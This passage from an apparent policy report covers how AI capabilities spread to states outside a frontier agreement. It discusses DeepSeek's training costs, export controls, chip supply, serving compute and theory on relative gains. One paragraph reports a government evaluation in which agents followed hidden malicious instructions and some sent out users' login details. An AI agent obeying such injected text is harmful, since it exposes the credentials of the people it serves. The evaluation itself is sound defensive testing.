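| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 38.8 | 50.8 | 42.0 | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| Editing code (Aider-Polyglot) | 16.0 | 45.3 | 49.6 | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 38.2 | 28.4 | 24.9 | 47.0 | 30.1 |

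V3 beat a seven-month-old version of GPT-4o on everything except factual questions, and had mixed results against a two-month-old version of Claude. R1 tied with o1 in mathematics and bug-fixing but did much worse on factual questions. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China.

R1 did less well when Cloutier and colleagues ran their own tests, scoring 12 points below o1-preview, the version of o1 that OpenAI released in September 2024. DeepSeek didn't close that gap until an update in May 2025.

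### What the $5.6 million paid for

Much of the excitement was about V3's price. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.664 million chip-hours for pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens (pieces of words), 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the rest of its training. The chips were Nvidia H800s, and DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour:

2,788,000 × $2 = $5.576 million

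The hours are plausible. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and a common rule of thumb allows six operations per parameter per token, so pretraining needed about

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

At 40% of peak speed, the rate assumed earlier for H100s, the chips could have performed about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. This check relies on the reported token count, because outsiders can verify a model's size but not how much text its developer used to train it.

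DeepSeek stated that the price covers only the final run. Like most published training costs, it leaves out research, staff and hardware. DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips would have cost about $63 million at the $31,000 H100 price used earlier. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series, and the $10,000 listed for V3's last training stage doesn't include the cost of making that model.

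In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted the $5.6 million as the cost of one training run, but not as the cost of catching up. He cited unconfirmed reports that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If the reports were right, the company's chips were worth about 180 times the advertised cost of training V3, and the cluster that trained the model had 4% of them.

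R1's cost became public in September 2025, when Nature published a revised version of the paper. Guo and colleagues list 147,000 H800 hours, or $294,000 at the same rental rate. Most of this was spent on a prototype called R1-Zero, and the final R1 run took 41,000 hours. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* noted that the total excludes roughly $6 million for the base model, V3. It also omits trial runs on a smaller model. Estimates of V3's full cost range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000*.

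### How DeepSeek saved compute

The largest saving came from a design called mixture of experts. V3 has 671 billion parameters, most of them divided into small networks known as experts. For each token, a router picks 8 of 256 experts and the rest stay idle, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025). Using all the parameters for every token would take about 18 times as many operations. The true saving is smaller, because a model that used all its parameters would probably perform better.

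The design works badly if the router keeps choosing the same few experts. Developers usually discourage this with a penalty during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead added a bonus to each expert's score in the router, lowering the bonus when the expert was overloaded and raising it when the expert was underused.

Other savings came from engineering. DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 16-bit ones but faster to process and smaller to store. It also arranged the work so that chips kept calculating while they exchanged data. DeepSeek had more to gain from this than a company with H100s, because its H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, have slower links between chips.

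For R1-Zero, DeepSeek used a cheap form of reinforcement learning. The model produced 16 answers to each question, and a program gave each answer a reward r, mainly for being correct. The training signal for answer i was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose that four of the 16 answers are right and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right answer a score of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes answers like the right ones more likely. Because this method compares answers with the group average, it doesn't need the second model of similar size that an older method uses to judge them. R1-Zero's score on the AIME mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training, without any human-written solutions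 to copy.

DeepSeek still benefited from other companies' work. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) traces mixture of experts to a Google translation system from 2020 and concludes that V3's architecture was not a sudden breakthrough. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They say they did not add any deliberately, but V3 may still have learned from them.

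### The dispute over export controls

American export controls were meant to slow Chinese AI, but some observers thought R1's release in January 2025 showed that they had backfired. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress by pushing its engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. DeepSeek's work on V3's chip-to-chip communication fits that account.

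Amodei replied that V3 was roughly on the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of a given capability was falling about fourfold a year, so a model as good as the leading American ones should by then have cost three or four times less to train. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two, so on trend it would have cost about eight times less. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If that means $30 million, V3 cost only about five times less.

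Amodei's argument undercuts the idea of a sudden Chinese breakthrough, but it supports the view that excluded states will gain access anyway. If V3's cost fit the existing downward trend, other followers can expect similar savings by waiting. He concluded otherwise because he expected leading companies to put every saving into better models, the performance effect discussed earlier.

He also denied that DeepSeek had been short of chips. He guessed that DeepSeek's reported 50,000 chips were within a factor of two or three of what the major American companies had, and thought that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. He argued that the shortage would come later, when building the most advanced AI required millions of chips.

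The timing of DeepSeek's chip purchases weakens both sides' evidence. The first controls, in 2022, allowed sales of the H800, which Washington didn't ban until October 2023. Nvidia confirmed that the chips used for R1 had arrived before the ban, so R1 couldn't show whether a ban on those chips would work.

Amodei argued that several companies could temporarily build good reasoning models because reasoning training was new and spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. He expected this "crossover point" to pass quickly as everyone spent more, a prediction that later releases could test.

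### What CAISI's tests found

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested DeepSeek's models several times. In September 2025 it compared R1, R1's May update and the newer V3.1 with four American models on 19 benchmarks. *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the best American model solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than V3.1. One American model matched V3.1's performance at 35% lower cost on average, so DeepSeek no longer had a clear price advantage.

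The security results matter to any state that hopes to use a downloaded model. CAISI hid malicious instructions in material that AI agents had to read. Agents running on the most secure DeepSeek model followed them 12 times as often as agents running on frontier American models, and some sent out users' login details. A tax office could not safely use such an agent, even if it read forms well. Chinese developers may have since improved on this. In a later CAISI test, no publicly available attack succeeded against Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

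Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the 2025 results as proof that "American AI dominates", which is a reason to read them with some care. CAISI's next major test of DeepSeek, published in May 2026 as NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, is harder to dismiss. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. It also found that V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American equivalent on five of seven tests, which an agency that only wanted to discredit the model would be unlikely to report.

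V4 Pro looked about two months behind the frontier on the tests DeepSeek chose, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind, level with GPT-5. V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored similarly on familiar public tests such as GPQA Diamond, where V4 Pro got 90% and GPT-5.5 got 96%. On CAISI's private programming test, V4 Pro got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

Like Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper, CAISI combined the tests by assuming that success depends on the gap between a model's ability θ and a task's difficulty δ:

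P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

It then converted ability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

### Whether the gap stayed closed

After R1, DeepSeek fell behind the frontier and lost its lead within China. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that Moonshot had the most capable Chinese model in November 2025. DeepSeek regained that position with V4 Pro in April 2026, 15 months after R1. By June, according to NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model, and its overall capabilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, which had been released six months earlier.

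Z.ai followed in August with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen safety controls. DeepSeek has meanwhile released lighter models. In July 2026, DeepSeek's *Change Log* listed scores for an updated V4-Flash that far exceeded those of the April preview of V4 Pro. Deccan Chronicle's *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (2026) covered another update in October, which DeepSeek promoted as faster, with shorter outputs and better scores.

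In the comparison of 17 benchmarks discussed earlier, the gap between open and closed models was smallest around R1's release and has grown since. This would be expected if Amodei is right about a crossover point. Cloutier and colleagues found the opposite trend, with open models catching up faster in each era.

Much of the disagreement comes from how each side scores R1. The 17-benchmark comparison treats each score separately, and R1 reached several of o1-preview's scores 4.3 months after o1-preview came out. Cloutier and colleagues measure the time until an open model matches the closed model's combined score, which took 8.5 months. Their figure for the next era was 4.8 months, which looks like rapid progress compared with 8.5 months but no progress compared with 4.3.

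Neither result is evidence of lasting parity. In January 2025, Amodei estimated that V3 was seven to ten months behind American models, and CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro falls within that range. The leaders stayed ahead, but only by months. Amodei had also forecast that export controls would greatly widen the gap in chips, so one might have expected the lag to grow more than it did. Distillation may be part of the reason it didn't.

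His spending forecast also looks doubtful. He expected leading companies to train models costing billions of dollars, but Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $140 million at the rental price assumed earlier. Still, 10²⁶ FLOP is around 30 times V3's pretraining compute.

### What this means for poorer states

DeepSeek showed that a company outside the leading country could get close to the frontier without the best available chips. But it was not a typical excluded actor. It had a reported $1 billion of chips and well over 100 researchers and engineers, whom Guo and colleagues list as contributors to R1. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but investors valued the company at $7 billion when it went public in January 2026. Both companies could also recruit from China's large pool of AI researchers. A state with $10 million could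 pay the advertised cost of renting chips for V3's training run, but not for the research that made such a cheap run possible.

Such a state gains more from using DeepSeek's work than from trying to repeat it. V3's weights take up 671 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on nine H100s that cost about $280,000 in total. The state could also download V3's base model and try to reproduce R1's reasoning training, which used 512 chips for less than 12 days. DeepSeek also fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 examples and published them for users with less hardware.

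An agreement that capped training could cut off later models of this kind. China is an excluded state under export controls, but it would probably be an incumbent in an agreement between Washington and Beijing, and the cap would apply to its companies too. V3's pretraining run and Kimi K2.5's training were both well over the limit in the MIRI draft.

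## Which inputs to advanced AI spread and which stay concentrated

DeepSeek published its methods and its models' weights, which anyone with a good internet connection could download within a day, but the Nvidia chips it used can't be copied that way. An excluded state that expects to gain access by waiting therefore needs to know which inputs to advanced AI it can copy and which it would have to buy or build.

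*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. It finds that national policies tend to name familiar end products, such as language models, but omit the materials, packaging and networking hardware that make those products usable. A state could make the same mistake when judging a promised sunset if it counted the models it could download but overlooked the machines needed to run them.

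### Copying a file and building a factory

A person can copy a trained model or a research paper exactly, without removing the original or understanding its contents. A 1-terabyte file takes about 2.2 hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection.

A chip factory is different because its owner can know exactly what a chip should look like and still fail to make enough working ones. If random defects occur on a silicon wafer with density D, the share of pieces of area A that have none is roughly

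Y = e^(−DA)

Larger pieces are therefore much harder to make. Epoch AI reports that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, shrank the pieces of silicon that do the computing from about 665 square millimetres in its best 2025 chip to about 400 in its 2026 chip, probably for this reason. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre (an invented figure), the smaller size would raise the share of pieces without defects from 26% to 45%, but each piece has less silicon to compute with. A more experienced manufacturer with a quarter as many defects would get 72% even at the larger size.

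Chipmakers reduce defects by practicing on a working production line, using machines that few companies can build. Barnett notes that new chipmaking processes have historically taken decades to mature.

### Weights, methods, data and people

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, they spread as fast as any other file. Before that, only security keeps them from spreading, and anyone who steals them once can make any number of copies.

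Published algorithms spread just as easily, although some of them help only developers with a lot of compute. Unpublished methods stay within a few companies until employees leave or outsiders work them out. But other developers can use distillation to reproduce some of a secret method's results without learning the method.

Some training data spreads easily, and some stays concentrated. Anyone can copy a public text collection, and a good one can save a lot of compute. For example, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) credits careful data selection and cleaning for OLMo 3.1 Think 32B matching Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. But records of how customers use a product stay with the company that sells it, and a state with few users of its own cannot easily replace them.

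Skilled people carry knowledge with them, but each can work in only one place at a time. According to Barnett, relatively few researchers can meaningfully advance the frontier. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that China equals or surpasses the United States in research talent, data and algorithms. A smaller excluded state has no comparable pool of researchers, and a ten-year limit on training might persuade its best engineers to leave.

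### Chips and the equipment that makes them

An AI chip combines logic, which does the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies the data. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* tracks how the leading designers divide the supply of advanced logic wafers, the packaging that joins logic to memory, and the memory itself. In its data, the Taiwanese company TSMC supplies both the wafers and the packaging. Stanford HAI reports that TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

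American export controls prevent Huawei from using TSMC and keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. Without these machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner, SMIC, fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Epoch AI doubts that China will have comparable machines of its own before 2030.

For now, memory limits Huawei even more. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a third of them with foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled or smuggled in. Nvidia will make 5.9 million much faster ones. Huawei's chips will supply as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s and Nvidia's as much as 23 million, so Huawei will produce just under 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. If it had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its share could stay around 1% through 2028.

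The 4% and 2% that Anthropic cites for 2026 and 2027 match a deliberately generous scenario in McGuire's December 2025 analysis, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. McGuire's median case assumes half as many chips and puts Huawei's share at under 3% in 2026 and 1% in 2027. Anthropic used the figures more favourable to Huawei, even though the lower ones would have suited its argument better. McGuire was arguing against looser export controls, but Epoch AI's later estimate for 2026 falls between his two cases.

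It is less clear whether Chinese chips are good enough to train a frontier model. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, failed to complete a run even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia's chips. But the Chinese company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that claim is technically plausible.

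Chips are also smuggled across borders. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, though the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) say in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips with a combined power of more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Smuggling on this scale matters, but chips still spread less easily than models, because smugglers have to bring in every chip, while a single stolen model can be copied for every laboratory in a country.

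### Who has the computing power now

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. The table compares the United States with China. The first three rows use Epoch AI's estimates, and the last uses figures from Stanford's report, as given by The Next Web (2026).

| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world AI compute acquired since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | 7 to 1 |
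| Leading chip designer's 2026 output, in H100-equivalents | 23 million (Nvidia) | 0.88 million (Huawei) | 26 to 1 |
| AI revenue of leading developers | OpenAI and Anthropic combined | six companies, about a tenth as much | 10 to 1 |
| Private AI investment in 2025 | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 23 to 1 |

China's position is much better in the first row, on computing power, than in the second, on production. The rows are not strictly comparable because Nvidia sells to the whole world, but part of the difference comes from foreign chips that China has bought or smuggled. If an agreement stopped that trade, the gap in computing power would move towards the gap in production.

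The American share of AI compute is still growing. The United States accounted for 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch AI estimates reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China has about 18% of AI chips but only 10% of the computing power, because many of its chips are weaker models.

Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The true share may be slightly lower because the underlying dataset, *AI Chip Owners*, leaves smuggled chips out of China's total.

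The companies that train the best models often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they used a little over a third of the world total, which Stanford HAI puts at 17.1 million. Much of the rest runs other companies' models or runs the systems that select which posts and advertisements people see.

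A state can have data centres on its territory without controlling them. Liu and Turobov count four positions in the supply chain for activity on Vietnamese soil but only one for local companies. Switzerland shows the opposite pattern, with nine positions for companies headquartered there and one for activity on its soil. An excluded state that attracts a foreign data centre may collect taxes from it and still lose access if the owner, or the owner's government, withdraws it.

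### Electricity and money

Electricity is far more widely available than chips, although the largest AI data centres now need as much as a city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the power capacity of the largest, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts, while San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

Cheap power gives a country only a small advantage in producing AI compute. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank study of 85 countries, finds that production costs differ by only 12–20% between them, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at world prices. Customers also care about stable regulation, data protection and good relations with the host government, and modest problems with any of these can cancel out the savings on electricity. Lokshin is writing about countries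 that want to export computing power. A state that serves only its own ministries has less need for foreign customers' trust, but it pays the same prices for hardware, provided suppliers are willing to sell to it.

Better chips also do more computing with the same electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 megawatts of power, about 18% as much as SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, but only 7% as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the data centre's capital cost at $6.4 billion for the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent.

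Money can move between countries within seconds, but few excluded states could raise enough to match the leaders. Epoch AI says worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year. The Next Web questions how much this spending achieves, since the best American models led the best Chinese ones by less than three percentage points in Stanford's comparison. Much of the money pays for serving customers, which doesn't improve test scores. A state also can't use money to make up for a lack of chips if nobody is allowed to sell it any.

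### Running one copy and serving a country

A frontier model may take tens of thousands of chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett puts the weights of the best open models, including Moonshot's Kimi, at around 1 terabyte.

To run such a model, a state needs enough chip memory to hold the weights, plus some working memory for the text being processed. If the working memory adds a quarter, one copy needs 1,250 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the state needs 16, which would cost about $500,000 at the price used earlier. Huawei plans a version of its newest chip with 144 gigabytes, which Epoch AI expects to sell for around $20,000. Nine of those would be enough, at a total of about $180,000. Models are getting bigger, though, and Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would need 44 H100s with the same extra quarter for working memory.

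Almost any government could pay for one copy, and inspectors might never see it, because the MIRI draft discussed earlier requires monitoring only for clusters larger than 16 H100s.

One copy can answer many people at once, but not a whole country. OpenAI's figures give a rough idea of how much compute a whole country would need. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to serve around a billion users. Half of its year-end total is about 870,000 H100-equivalents, or one for every 1,150 users. At that rate, a country with 10 million users would need about 8,700. The chips would cost $270 million at $31,000 each, and the whole data centre would cost nearly $700 million at Horinger's capital cost per unit. It would draw about 12 megawatts, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 and the equipment around it, so most countries would run short of chips long before power.

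This estimate could be wrong in either direction. OpenAI serves several models of different sizes, and a state might ration use or choose a smaller model. But most of OpenAI's users in 2025 were asking occasional questions, while an AI agent may work for hours without stopping. If each copy needs m chips and can run b agents at once, then A agents need

N = m × A / b

chips. Suppose that a copy on 16 H100s can run 100 agents (an invented figure). A ministry with 1,000 agents would need 160 chips, but an economy with 100,000 would need 16,000. If each copy could run only 20 agents, the economy would need 80,000. By then the state would need as many chips as a developer uses to train a frontier model, and it would need them for as long as the agents kept working.

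The 2,300 H100s in the earlier example of a $10 million training run could hold 143 copies of the 1-terabyte model and, by the OpenAI comparison, serve about 2.6 million people. A small country that bought those chips for training could therefore also use them to make a downloaded model widely available, but a country of 50 million would need more.

### Which restrictions diffusion would undo

Restrictions on knowledge are the most likely to fail before they expire, because no government can recall a method or a set of weights once it is public. Secrecy can slow the spread of unpublished methods but is unlikely to stop it. A state that wants to run one good model for its hospitals or tax office needs little more than the model's weights and a few dozen chips.

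Restrictions on chips will probably stay effective much longer, because each new buyer needs more chips, and one company's factories make nearly all the best ones. The gap in scale may keep growing in the meantime. Epoch AI finds that the record for the largest AI data centre by computing power has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

Better training methods could weaken chip controls. Barnett warns that if developers learn to train one large model across many small clusters, they will no longer need a single large site that inspectors can easily find. They would still need as many chips in total.

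China's own factories could do more to weaken the controls, at least for a state that wants a fixed level of capability. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but roughly equal to Stanford HAI's figure for the whole world's AI compute. If Huawei exported 1% of that output, the buyers could serve well over 100 million people at OpenAI's 2025 level of use. Chip controls can therefore preserve the leaders' advantage for a decade without keeping today's level of service scarce for that long.

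The value of a sunset depends on which restrictions it ends. If a training limit expires in year ten but the chip controls stay, a state that makes no chips of its own would be allowed to train large models but would lack the hardware. Ending the chip controls would help that state more, because it could already have copied the methods and weights but would still be short of chips.

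## Whether catching up to a fixed level is enough

The spread of AI capabilities may bring an excluded state up to the frontier as it stood when the agreement was signed, but still leave it years behind the leaders. Whether the state then has grounds for complaint depends on its original objection.

"Exclusion" can mean that a state lacks something it needs, or that it has less than others. A complaint about need is absolute and ends once the state reaches the level it needs, while a complaint about having less is relative and lasts as long as anyone is ahead. Suppose capability could be scored, and a state needs a score of 50. It starts at 10, while the leader has 50. Ten years later, diffusion has brought the state to 60, but the performance effect has taken the leader to 200. The state has everything it needed, yet the gap has grown from 40 points to 140. Measured as a ratio, though, the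 gap has shrunk, since the leader has gone from five times the state's score to a little over three times.

### When states care about gaps

Scholars of international relations have long disagreed about how much states mind such gaps. Realists, who stress that no higher authority protects states from one another, think they mind a great deal. Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, argued that a state will turn down an arrangement with large benefits if it expects its partner to gain more. Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, discusses the formula Grieco used, which in simpler notation is

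U = g − k(h − g)

Here g is the state's own gain, h is the other state's gain and k is the state's sensitivity to gaps, which Grieco assumed to be above zero even between allies. Suppose a cheaper training method is worth 10 to an excluded state and 15 to the leader. The excluded state's utility is 10 − k(15 − 10), or 10 − 5k, so it welcomes the method if k is below 2. If k is 3, its utility is −5, and it considers itself worse off even though the method has improved its hospitals.

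Lieshout objects that Grieco ignores what would happen without the arrangement. A state that faces certain destruction will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more than it does. The same applies to an AI agreement, because refusing to sign may not stop the leaders. If the state would gain 5 outside the agreement while the leader gained 30, its utility would be 5 − 25k, which is lower than the 10 − 5k it would get by signing, however much weight k it gives to the gap.

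He also argues that states are less sensitive to gaps when their capabilities already differ greatly. Guyana, for example, has less reason to compare itself with the United States than with Venezuela, which claims much of its territory.

The number of rivals matters too. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern about gaps can obstruct cooperation between two states but matters much less among several. A simple case shows why. Suppose a state cares only about its own gain minus the average gain of its rivals, and a deal would give it 10 and its partner 15. With n states in total, its score is

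g − h/(n − 1)

If the state's only rival is the partner, the score is −5 and the state refuses. If it has five rivals and the other four gain nothing, the score is 7 and it accepts. In AI, the United States and China are close to the two-state case, while most excluded states have several neighbours and competitors.

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, traced the concern about gaps to the constraints that states face, where others had treated it as a fixed preference. The threat of force is the most important of these constraints. Suppose two states split something worth 100 equally, and one of them could fight for all of it with a chance p of winning, at a cost c. Attacking pays if

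100p − c > 50

If better AI raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, the stronger state gains by attacking whenever war would cost it less than 20. The weaker state can tolerate the gap if war would cost its rival 30, but not if it would cost 10. AI could change both p and the cost of war, since cheap drones and cyberattacks may make force less costly and more likely to succeed.

In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993), Grieco accepts Powell's model as constructive but thinks it leaves out other reasons to fear gaps. He is harsher on Snidal, whose assumptions he says avoid the realist argument, and Snidal responds with a further proof that does not need them. Miller (2024), in *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, sides with Powell's approach, arguing that if the security environment determines how much states care about gaps,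 simply assuming that they care explains nothing. Miller adds that when states divide a fixed good such as territory, one side's gain has to be the other's loss. This is true of only some uses of AI.

### Clinics, networks and export markets

If an older model reads X-rays accurately enough, an excluded state has most of what it wanted, and its patients get no sicker when a hospital abroad buys a better model. According to the World Bank's *La promesa de la inteligencia artificial* (2026), developing countries usually gain most by adapting AI to local conditions, and entrepreneurs can start from existing open models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. People who can't read or can't afford a smartphone may need a service that works through voice calls on a basic phone, and a newer model alone would not provide that.

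An older model used in medicine still has to be accurate enough, and doctors would need to test that for each disease. In tutoring, whether an older model is enough can also depend on what other students use. Learning to read is valuable whatever other children learn, but a student competing for a job abroad may suffer if rivals had better tutors.

In cyber defence, what counts as good enough depends on the attacker. Suppose attackers obtain a model that finds new kinds of flaws in month a, a ministry obtains an equally good one in month d, and the ministry then needs p months to repair its systems. It is exposed for

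d + p − a

months, or not at all if the result is negative. Let repairs take three months. An organisation with access from the start, facing attackers who get the model in month five, finishes two months early. A ministry that must wait for the same open-weight release as the attackers is exposed for three months. If a hostile government had the model from the start, the ministry is exposed for eight. Every jump in attacking skill could reopen the window, so a lag of about half a year, which is typical of open-weight models on cyber tasks, can be decisive even if the ministry always catches up.

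In April 2026, for example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. ORF Middle East, a think tank, estimates that roughly fifty organisations have access. Leicht, in *Cut Off*, describes officials in allied capitals reading the list of partners and finding only a few American corporations. *Claude Mythos and the Global South's AI Governance Dilemma* (Modern Diplomacy, 2026) treats time to prepare as the main benefit of early access. Excluded states benefit when the partners fix widely used software, but the partners have little reason to inspect another country's tax portal.

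Export competition lies between these cases. Suppose a software firm in an excluded state pays $10 an hour and its foreign rival pays $40. Using an older model, the firm finishes a job in five hours, for $50. The rival, using a newer model, finishes in two hours, for $80, so the firm wins the contract even though it is less productive. If a still better model lets the rival finish in one hour, for $40, the firm can match that only by cutting wages to $8 an hour. Ignoring the price of the models, the firm can undercut its rival until the rival is four times as productive, because the firm's wages are a quarter of the rival's.

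The United Nations University's *Algorithm divide* argues that developing countries need frontier models, computing infrastructure and proprietary data to have a comparative advantage. Under standard trade theory, that claim is too strong, because a country that is worse at producing everything still has a comparative advantage in whatever it is least bad at. But falling behind can push a country into less valuable work at lower wages, even if its firms keep exporting.

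### From "nuclear apartheid" to chip tiers

The charge of technological apartheid has a nuclear precedent. In February 1998, The Christian Science Monitor's *Dispel South Asia's Nuclear Cloud* applied the term "nuclear apartheid" to American sanctions aimed at Pakistan's nuclear ambitions. India tested five nuclear devices that May, and an adviser to its prime minister used the same phrase to defend the tests.

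In *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998), Jaswant Singh objected to different standards of national security for different countries. He wrote that nuclear weapons protected the five recognised nuclear powers and their allies, but not Africa or southern Asia. If deterrence worked for the West, he saw no reason why it wouldn't work for India.

India first tested a nuclear device in 1974, so by 1998 it had possessed the basic capability for 24 years, but this had not ended the complaint. Singh gave particular weight to 1995, when the parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely. India had never signed the treaty, which had promised only a decision about extension after its original 25-year term, not an end to the restrictions. Even so, Singh thought the extension made an unequal arrangement permanent.

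A critic in the South Asian magazine Himal rejected this account of India's motives, dismissing the apartheid argument as an apology for the bomb and pointing out that India was more secure than it had been a decade earlier. The Arms Control Association's *Indian Ambitions and the Limits of American Influence* attributes the tests both to a consensus that nuclear weapons were essential for security and to a public thirst for international recognition. Singh himself wrote at length about China and Pakistan, so his case included the military fears in Powell's argument as well as the complaint about status.

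Writers on AI have made much the same charge, often without using the word "apartheid". In Völkerrechtsblog's *Rationed Intelligence* (2026), Shivam Kumar compares the Non-Proliferation Treaty with a US rule of January 2025, rescinded that May, that sorted countries wanting AI chips into three tiers. Kumar doesn't use the word, but he objects that countries in the middle tier had no forum in which to contest their place, no right to an explanation and no appeal.

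The rule shows that the absolute and relative complaints can differ widely. A middle-tier country could import chips equal to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s over three years before stricter licensing applied. At OpenAI's 2025 ratio of one chip per 1,150 users, that many chips would serve over 57 million people. Many countries could have met their ordinary needs within the limit and still resented their middle-tier ranking.

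### What other governments ask for

Outside the United States and China, most public demands are for less than parity. Zenobia Chan (2026), in the Straits Times article *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy*, argues that many public agencies and small firms care more about price than about small differences in test scores. A model that works well in English may also be of little use in Khmer or Burmese. Chen's *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (2026) reports that delegates at a Shanghai conference in July 2026 worried about advanced computing becoming concentrated in rich economies. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, has called for technology that is "global and open-source" instead of "national, and exclusive", according to IPS News.

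Uninterrupted access became a more urgent demand after the June 2026 suspension of foreign access to Anthropic's best models. The Australian Lowy Institute's *Power dilution and the AI chokepoint* took the suspension as proof that a foreign government can withdraw access and leave users without recourse. Chan also warns about the cost of switching once an agency has built its routines around one supplier. ORF Middle East therefore advises middle powers to plan their exit options and considers Chinese open-weight models sufficient for most business work. NYU DRI's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide* argues that being able to switch suppliers does not provide full technological sovereignty.

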